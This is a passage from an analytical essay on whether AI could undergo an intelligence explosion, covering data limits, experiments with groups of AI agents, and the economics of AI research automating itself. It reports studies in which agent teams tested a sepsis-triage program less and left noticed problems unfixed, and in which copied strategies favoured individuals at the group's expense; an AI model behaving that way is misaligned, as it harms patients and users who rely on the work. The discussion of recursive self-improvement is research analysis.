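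After ten rounds, the first sum is 10 and the second is about 1.55. The second never exceeds 1.65, so the loss need not build up as long as developers keep the originals. People who passed on skills by word of mouth often had no original to go back to.

### Whether human knowledge is a ceiling

*Limits to Learning*, an essay that draws on Henrich, argues that data limits every kind of intelligence. On this view, neither people nor AIs can be much cleverer than the culture they learn from. The essay asks whether you would rather have an IQ of 200 or early access to all the research papers of the next 50 years.

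Research on language models gives the argument some support. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that a model's error in predicting text roughly follows

error = floor + a / (model size)^x + b / (amount of data)^y

where a, b, x and y are positive constants. A larger model reduces only the middle term. If the data stays the same, even an infinitely large model is left with the last one.

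That formula describes how well a model predicts text, which is different from how well it solves problems. Models can also produce new data by trying things and checking the results, as AlphaGo Zero did. The same method has since worked outside Go, which the essay treats as a special case. In 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that first learned from human text and then practised on problems whose answers a program could check. The practice included no worked solutions, yet the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to over 70.

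A sceptic could say that the models already had the ability before they practised. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) let models make many attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, the original models solved more problems than the versions that had practised. Practice seemed to make good answers more frequent without adding new ones, and it narrowed the range of what the models tried.

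This objection is harder to defend after 2026, when AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. According to Epoch AI, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 percent in April to 25 percent in August, and 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These systems may mostly have recombined the human methods they learned, but *Limits to Learning* describes Einstein's discoveries in the same way, so recombination can evidently produce new knowledge. AI systems start from human knowledge and have gone beyond it, at least on problems where a machine can check the answer.

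### Waiting for the results

The essay's argument is more convincing for questions that only observation or experiment can answer. Yudkowsky remarks that thinking twice as fast would mostly leave astronomers more frustrated about limited telescope time. He also suggests a way to tell which fields faster thinking would help. If a laboratory closes at night so that its researchers can sleep, the researchers are the bottleneck. The equipment is the bottleneck at particle accelerators, which run around the clock.

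He expects a fast-thinking AI to invest in better instruments and to get more out of existing data. He suggested that if pure thought could predict the shapes of proteins, machines that build things molecule by molecule would probably follow very soon. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins, but six years later nobody has built such machines. One missed forecast doesn't refute his general argument, but it does show that a lot of physical work can remain after an intellectual problem is solved.

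Robots could do some of that work, but they can't be copied like software. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* points out that each robot has to be built from physical components, so production would take time to catch up even if robots' abilities improved overnight.

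## What groups of AI agents have shown

Most experiments on groups of AI agents use between two and 100 agents, far fewer than the million copies in Henrich's equation. But researchers can change a group's size, or what its members share, without changing the minds in it.

### Notes that outlive their writers

*TerraLingua* (2026) simulates a world in which agents' writing remains after they die. Each run starts with twenty agents, all using a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, on a grid with scattered food. They can forage, steal, have offspring, and leave notes that others can read and edit. No agent lives longer than 100 time steps, and a run can last 3,000. The researchers ran the simulation five times under each of eight conditions, then used another language model to identify which notes built on which others.

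When food was scarce and agents could read the notes, the longest chain of notes in a run averaged 175 steps. In one run, early greetings led to project ideas, then to a protocol for sharing energy and a master plan. Chains stayed short when agents could write notes but not read them. When food was plentiful, the longest chain averaged 102 steps. The researchers think scarcity encouraged agents to cooperate, but the agents with plenty of food also had longer memories, so either difference could explain their shorter chains.

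These chains look like cumulative culture, but it is much less clear that the agents benefited from them. The populations that couldn't read notes lasted longest, averaging about 2,250 steps, compared with 1,670 for those with the longest chains. The researchers suggest that agents with less to read had easier decisions to make. If anything, the notes seem to have been a distraction, unlike the Netsilik's knowledge of seals, which kept them alive.

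*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) reports that accumulated knowledge did help in a system called POLIS. Four small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters each, propose solutions to practice problems. A solution enters a shared memory only if every other model accepts it, and the models then train on the stored solutions. Their average scores on four tests of mathematics and science rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points.

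Much of that gain doesn't require a group. Zhuang also tested six ways for a model to improve alone. The best of them raised the weakest model's score by 12.9 points, compared with 15.8 in POLIS. For the strongest model, the figures were 3.8 and 8.8.

The most important part of POLIS was the checking. Without it, the four models' average score fell from 54.8 to 37.8, below the 41.5 they had scored before this training. So a population that learns from everything its members produce can end up worse than it began, much as language models did when each learned only from its predecessor's text.

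### A code for an alien patient

Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *GLOSSOGEN*, tested whether agents can pass on something new. Pairs of agents had to treat an imaginary alien. One could see the symptoms and the other had the treatment manual, and in the hardest version they could exchange only 150 characters per patient. Plain English was too long, so pairs of leading Anthropic and OpenAI models made up codes during discussions allowed between patients. In one code, "@L12gA" meant sounding a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. Most attempts under the 150-character limit still failed. Two weaker open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, never developed a code.

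The researchers then replaced one member of each pair with a newcomer that could read up to ten earlier rounds, but not the discussions in which the pair had agreed on the code. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had read, though some codes were much easier to learn than others. One GPT-5.4 pair treated 97 percent of patients successfully after the swap, compared with 85 percent when the original pair continued. With one of Claude Opus 4.7's codes, success was 55 percent after the swap and 94 percent without it. Llama partly learned codes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had invented, but was much less successful than the stronger newcomers.

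Llama was like the bumblebees and chimpanzees that learned to open a box they couldn't work out alone, but the invention came from another model instead of a human trainer. A few strong models might therefore be able to supply inventions to many weaker ones. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues say only that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture, which is fair, because passing a code on once can't show whether it would improve, or even survive, over ten generations.

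### One agent or many for the same budget

A hundred agents use roughly a hundred times as much computing power as one, so a fair test has to give the single agent as much computing power as the whole team. Many reported advantages of teams then disappear. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. They used Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models and gave the single agent and each team the same number of thinking tokens. The single agent did at least as well as the teams unless it had trouble using the text it was given. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a team with three roles scored 1.5 percentage points higher than a single agent, a difference well within the noise. The team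 only tied with the single agent even with two to three times as much computing power.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, collected results from nine studies. Teams of agents did no better than a single model in 74 percent of the comparisons where the single model made several attempts or had a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the percentage may be too high for the field as a whole. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also had five copies of a small Llama model debate multiple-choice questions. They got 56.7 percent right, while a majority vote among separate answers got 58.1 percent without using more compute. All five copies agreed on a wrong answer in 16.4 percent of the debates, compared with 2.4 percent of the time when the five answers were produced separately.

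Exam questions may be a poor test of teamwork, because every copy of a model sees the same question and has little to tell the others. Teams have more to share on longer jobs. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams with four or five workers wrote better programs than a single agent, but they cost more and some took at least 3.5 times as long.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the most informative test at an equal budget. The researchers gave 100 agents, all running Qwen3.8-27B, 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips or writing a mathematical proof that a computer could check. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. The agents worked either alone or in ten separate teams of ten, whose members shared a forum. On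 four tasks, the researchers also tried a single team of 100.

The teams of ten beat the individuals on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 percent higher on average. On the proof, the best individual scored 19 out of 100 and the best team 55. The teams of ten also beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8 to 30 percent.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a model much like Henrich's, in which progress comes from the luckiest of many attempts:

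expected best score = average score + (standard deviation × lead of the best of N attempts)

On one machine-learning task, individual agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts is about 2.51 standard deviations above average and the best of ten about 1.54. So

100 individuals: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7

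10 teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1

The teams had fewer attempts, but working together raised their average score enough to more than make up for that. A single team of 100 has only one attempt, so it has to be much better than a team of ten to win. It was not, and on all four tasks the average score fell as the team grew from 64 agents to 100.

Copying may be the reason. In one team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's best solution within ten minutes. That helps a small team, but it can push a large one towards a single approach. The result for large teams is less certain than the rest, because the researchers ran each size only one to five times, and the forum's index showed the largest teams only the newest and unread posts. A better-organised team of 100 might do better, but adding a manager probably wouldn't help, since managed teams of ten did worse than independent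 agents on all three tasks where the researchers compared them.

People in Derex and Boyd's virus game also did better in small, partly separate groups, though those groups swapped members and the ten teams never exchanged anything. Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, studied what groups should exchange and when. In their game, ten simulated players combine elements to discover new ones, such as water and fire to make steam. A language model wrote and gradually improved rules for who should tell whom about which combinations. The best rules led to 37 percent more discoveries than standard arrangements such as pairs that visit one another. Some of these rules kept groups apart at first and mixed their knowledge later.

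What the players shared mattered more than how they were connected. When the researchers kept the same partners and timing but picked the shared information at random, discoveries fell from 88 to 67, about as many as players made without sharing. The rules' advantage was 17 percent with six players and 49 percent with 20, which suggests that choosing what to share becomes more important as groups grow. However, most of the players were simple models of human choice. With players running Gemini 3.0 Flash, the advantage was 16 percent.

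### Where larger groups did worse

Agents that act for different people may not share a goal. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users whose AI assistants played games with one another. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the assistants' strategies in advance, with instructions to favour either the group or themselves. Users then tended to copy the model and instructions chosen by users who were earning more. The table shows how well the population eventually did, where 0 percent is the worst possible outcome and 100 percent is the best.

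| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Contributing to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Part of this collapse comes from the games themselves. The shared fund doubles whatever players pay in and divides the total equally. A player who pays in 1 gets back 0.50 in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. People would face the same temptation not to pay. The strategies also couldn't communicate or recognise one another, so the experiment doesn't show that AI agents cooperate worse than people. But it reveals a weakness in copying the most successful, the kind of learning that drives improvement in Henrich's equation. Such copying can spread behaviour that earns one person more at everyone else's expense as easily as it spreads better fishing nets.

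Separate AI agents did worse than a single agent in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), even when they could communicate. In one simulation, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64 percent of the best possible value. When each researcher had a separate agent, the agents achieved 30 percent if they could message one another and 7 percent if they couldn't. Agents in larger teams were also less likely to act. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 percent of the agents in teams of four took some action, but only 10 percent did in teams of 16.

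Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents can neglect a problem even when they share a goal. They asked either a single Claude agent or a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model, to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program couldn't both catch nearly every case and meet its cost target. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The two smallest gaps among the models were about 1 and 5 points. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. So a model's ability when it works alone is a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

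Agents in the sepsis teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix problems they noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, and it accounted for most of the gap. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety and give every agent a written safety specification. Clearer instructions also helped in Paliskara and colleagues' simulated clinic, where each patient had a separate Opus 5 agent. They raised the team's success rate from 70.5 percent to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for one agent serving every patient. At least some of the losses in groups therefore come from poor organisation, which developers can fix without making the agents cleverer.

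Having many similar agents causes another problem. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and language-model agents received the same traffic warning. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged under 60 minutes, but none of the agents did. The researchers think people may have done better because they reacted in more varied ways, although the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

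### Ten thousand agents and a single prompt

The group of agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, was far larger than the groups in these experiments. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If every agent worked the whole time, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

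A month later, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

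The two results don't separate the effect of using many agents from the effect of using a more able model. The manuscripts show that a strong model can produce a lot of new mathematics with very little direction, but they may be the work of many agents, since a system can start many copies of a model in response to one prompt. The tasks also differed. The 10,000 agents had one particular problem to solve, while the model that wrote the manuscripts could fail on nine problems in ten and still produce hundreds of results.

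How much the number of agents mattered depends on how likely each one was to succeed. Suppose the agents had worked independently, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof. Then 10,000 agents would have had a 63 percent chance of success and 100 agents only a 1 percent chance, so having so many agents would have been decisive. If each agent had instead had a 1 in 100 chance, 100 agents would already have reached 63 percent, and most of the 10,000 would have been unnecessary. The real agents worked together, which makes the effect of their number even harder to estimate. To separate the effect of numbers from that of ability, someone would have to give the same problem to 100 agents and to 1,000 agents running the same model.

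On a smaller scale, Wang and colleagues found that having more agents can partly make up for lower ability. A team of ten Qwen agents costs about as much as one or two agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. At equal cost, teams of Qwen agents beat five Sol agents on four of eight tasks. On the proof, one Sol agent beat one Qwen team, but eight Qwen teams beat five Sol agents by 52.0 to 47.9. The Llama and Qwen3 pairs never invented a code, which suggests that a group may need a minimum level of ability, though nobody tested whether a hundred such agents would invent one.

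All of this evidence on group size comes from groups working for hours or days, whereas human culture built up over many generations. The decisive experiment on cumulative culture would hold a model fixed, repeatedly replace its copies, and test whether later copies solve problems that earlier ones couldn't. *TerraLingua* includes successive generations but doesn't show that later ones were more capable, and POLIS shows growing ability but retrains the models along the way. None of these studies has found a critical population like the one in Henrich's equation. Wang and colleagues' experiment also used a program to pick out the best attempt. Many real problems have no such program, so a large group could produce an excellent answer without anyone noticing.

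## Whether gains in intelligence can be reinvested

Growth in intelligence speeds up by itself only if some of the gain goes back into whatever produces intelligence. A group of agents can solve a famous problem without making the next group any more capable. Animals, people and AI systems differ greatly in how much of their gains they can reinvest.

### Three loops

A clever chimpanzee may raise more young, but it can't make useful mutations appear sooner or choose which ones its young inherit. The genetic evolution of brains runs no faster in a clever species than in a dull one. It may even run more slowly, because mammals with larger brains take longer to grow up and so have fewer generations per century.

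People do reinvest the gains from their intelligence, but mostly in ways that leave the brain itself much as it was in Archimedes' time. Better farming fed more people, who on Kremer's account had more ideas. Writing, schools and laboratories made each person's thinking more productive.

AI systems have begun to help design their successors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available figures. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model put the figure at roughly 4 times for its own staff. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But writing code is only part of research. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes* (2026), infers from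 the eightfold rise only that each researcher plausibly works more than twice as fast.

The loop in which AI helps improve AI is partly closed, because people still do some of the research and a better algorithm can't add chips to a data centre.

### The threshold for speeding up

Whether a closed loop would lead to faster and faster growth depends on two exponents. Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which

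growth rate of technology = c × (research effort)^λ / (technology level)^β

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once the technology has doubled.

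With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. But effort might rise in step with the technology. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and a better algorithm lets them do the same work with half the computing power. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If effort and technology always double together, the equation becomes

growth rate of technology = c × (technology level)^(λ − β)

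When λ exceeds β by 0.3, each doubling of the technology multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, so the next doubling takes about 19 percent less time. When λ falls short of β by 0.3, each doubling takes about 23 percent longer than the one before. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

| λ − β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
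| +0.3 | 12 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| −0.3 | 12 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 | 78 |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings take only about 64 months in total, after which the equation gives an infinite level of technology. No real technology can reach that, so λ must eventually fall or β must rise. In the bottom row, growth slows but never stops. This is a milder slowdown than in Yudkowsky's case of k below 1, where the total gain has a ceiling.

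The threshold is higher while people still do part of the work. If doubling the technology raises research effort by only about 40 percent (half a doubling on a log scale), growth speeds up only when λ/2 exceeds β.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the effort put into improving it. Thorstad cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in computer chips fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years, but only because by 2014 the industry was putting about 18 times as much effort into improving them.

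That sounds like strong support for Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion, but it is weaker than it looks. When a technology grows at a steady rate, the extra effort must exactly make up for the extra difficulty, so

λ × growth rate of effort = β × growth rate of technology

and therefore

r = λ / β = growth rate of technology / growth rate of effort

where r is the return to research. Growth speeds up when r is above 1, provided that effort rises in step with the technology. From 1971 to 2014, chips went through about 21.5 doublings, while an eighteenfold rise in effort is about 4.2 doublings. That puts r at about 5. Ideas for better chips did get harder to find, but so slowly that progress would have sped up if research effort had grown as fast as the chips' capacity did.

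For farming, Thorstad reports that spending on research in developed countries rose by more than 60 percent from 1971 to 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. If yields rose by about half over those 20 years and λ is 1, then β is about 1.6 and r is only about 0.6. The calculation is crude, because research can take many years to affect a harvest, but it suggests that the two industries are on opposite sides of the threshold, even though ideas got harder to find in both.

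Here too, the estimate of r depends on the choice of scale. It is 5 if a doubling of capacity counts as a doubling of the technology. If the technology were measured by the usefulness of chips instead, and that usefulness doubled only four times in that period, r would be about 1.

### Estimates for AI software

For AI software, researchers usually measure technology by algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method reaches the same ability with a third of the computing power, efficiency has tripled. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from the past record that fully automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns, even without additional chips.

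Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, right at the threshold, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They then account for AI doing only part of the research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score for AI models, and estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For research effort to double as well, each point would have to make research about 15 percent more productive. They estimate that since the launch of coding agents each point has added only about 9 percent, so doubling efficiency multiplies research effort by only about 1.5. The loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, although they think it is getting stronger.

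This conclusion depends heavily on how fast efficiency is growing, and published estimates differ. The table keeps the other figures the same.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Return to research (r) | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the current 9 percent would already be enough. The tenfold estimate covers the whole process of building a model, while the threefold one covers only the first stage, pretraining. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The inputs are uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has been growing much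 faster than threefold a year, r is lower than in the table.

Past growth in efficiency may also overstate what a company could achieve with a fixed supply of chips. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, and training runs have been getting larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A company trains its 2026 model with three times as much computing power as its 2025 model. The old algorithms would have needed ten times the 2025 amount to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. If the company had tested the new algorithms with only the 2025 amount, the gain would have been 2.5-fold.

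Davidson considers this a small correction, which is fair if r is well above 1. But if research inputs tripled over the same year, these numbers imply a drop in r from about 1.1 to 0.8, below the threshold of 1.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. An AI system that could improve only its own design would have missed the larger gain. However, AI systems could also help choose or write training data, and the balance may be different in large models.

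### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

Adding AI researchers doesn't help much if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs for its products, with the rest going into experiments and other training.

How much this limit matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose the amount of thinking rises 100-fold while computing power for experiments stays the same. If research effort is the square root of thinking times the square root of experiments, effort rises tenfold. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing and researchers already had more ideas than they could test, effort doesn't rise at all. In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case is closer to the truth by studying changes in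 the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson accept that progress could be slowed by experiments that need a lot of computing power and by the months it takes to train a new system from scratch, but they think there are ways around both. For example, greater efficiency reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This works less well for algorithms that show their value only in very large training runs, because small experiments would miss them. These algorithms may be a bigger obstacle to a runaway than Davidson's correction to r suggests.

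Choosing better experiments would also help. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data or predicting human preferences. The model being tested decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, kept the same for every model, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

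Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline (plausible range 1.15 to 4.4), meaning it needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. The efficiency of leading models doubled about every 14 months before December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

Growth in the models' final scores didn't speed up in the same way. Relative to the experts' scores, they doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The two results are compatible because progress on a task slows as the easy improvements run out. Suppose an expert reaches 90 percent of the final score after 10 hours and needs another 30 for the rest. A model that takes all 40 hours to reach 90 percent is a quarter as efficient as the expert, while a model that matches the expert after 40 hours is equally efficient. The second model's score is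 only 11 percent higher, but its measured efficiency is four times as high.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 solutions that the models had submitted, and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. Most of the solutions were tuned versions or combinations of known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either, and a 40-chip-hour task may be too short for that, so this may be a less serious weakness than it seems.

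The tasks were also easier than real research in some ways. A program scored each attempt quickly, and nobody tested whether the models could choose problems worth solving. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, two models' efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient with chip time, but the total cost rose by 53 percent. This suggests that more thinking can replace some experiments, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true effect could be zero.

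### A sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

TasteVal measures one step in the loop, while OpenAI's pretraining record covers the loop's output. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A perplexity of 3 means the model is as unsure about the next token as if it had to choose among three equally likely ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their progress and set shared safety standards.

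*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. Loss, the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year at first and then by about 14 percent a year.

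Loss leaves out much of a model's capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own record and noted that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

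A measure that missed so much progress before 2026 could also exaggerate the progress since. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader capability indexes don't show the same break in trend. METR's researchers hypothesise that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. Toby Ord also worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that the test data was limited.

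Even if the speed-up is real, it may not come from AI improving AI. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and one of its leaders described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. The company may have fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and then trained larger models in quick succession. That would produce a one-time sharp fall in loss without a feedback loop.

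Progress on other measures has sped up before without much help from AI agents. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist noted in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the first change. Both changes could have come from large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic might have adopted later. A self-sustaining loop should keep speeding progress up, but each company's progress seems to have sped up only once.

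Fast growth alone is poor evidence that gains in intelligence are being reinvested. Growth can rise because AI has become a better researcher or because a company has bought more chips and hired more people. In the growth equation, if λ is 0.5 and a company triples its inputs, its growth rate rises by 73 percent at first, even if AI contributes nothing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training chips.

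Leading companies are unlikely to stop buying chips to run that test. But they could publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI agents, and how many of their technical advances came from AI. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027. If AI finds those algorithms and the next models find more on the same number of chips, that will be much better evidence of a loop than a fall in loss.

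### What animals and laboratories can tell us

The argument from animal history loses most of its force because animals lack this loop. If cleverer animals can't speed up the process that builds brains, there will be no runaway whether the returns to intelligence are high or low. In the earlier Bayes calculation, this means setting the chance that biology blocks a runaway to 100 percent, which leaves the odds even. Animals can still provide evidence about how much ability more brain tissue adds, which is part of what a forecaster of AI needs to know. But the lack of a runaway in any number of species can't show whether λ exceeds β in AI research.

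The history of human research is harder to set aside, because AI systems are taking on the same kind of work. Drugs, crops and chips all became harder to improve. Some of this difficulty may come from human limits, such as the years a young scientist spends catching up with a field, which a copied model doesn't need to repeat. But the easiest discoveries run out however clever the researcher is.

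Yudkowsky describes how a loop could fizzle if the gain from any amount of work were only its natural logarithm. 1,000 units of work would then produce a gain of 6.908. Adding that gain to the original work gives 1,006.908 units, which would produce a gain of 6.915, so reinvesting the entire first gain would increase the next one by only 0.007. The history of chips suggests that returns needn't diminish nearly that steeply, though they may still diminish too fast for a runaway, as they seem to have done with crops.

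A loop can also be strong at first and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of building a model than with others, which they think will probably cause "growth spurts". Once the parts AI can improve need very few resources, the other parts limit the whole process, much as in Thorstad's argument about slow components. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden include a similar limit in their model, based on how far software is from the best possible. Growth could therefore speed up for several doublings, with λ above β the whole time, and then slow down because AI had used up the improvements it was good at finding.
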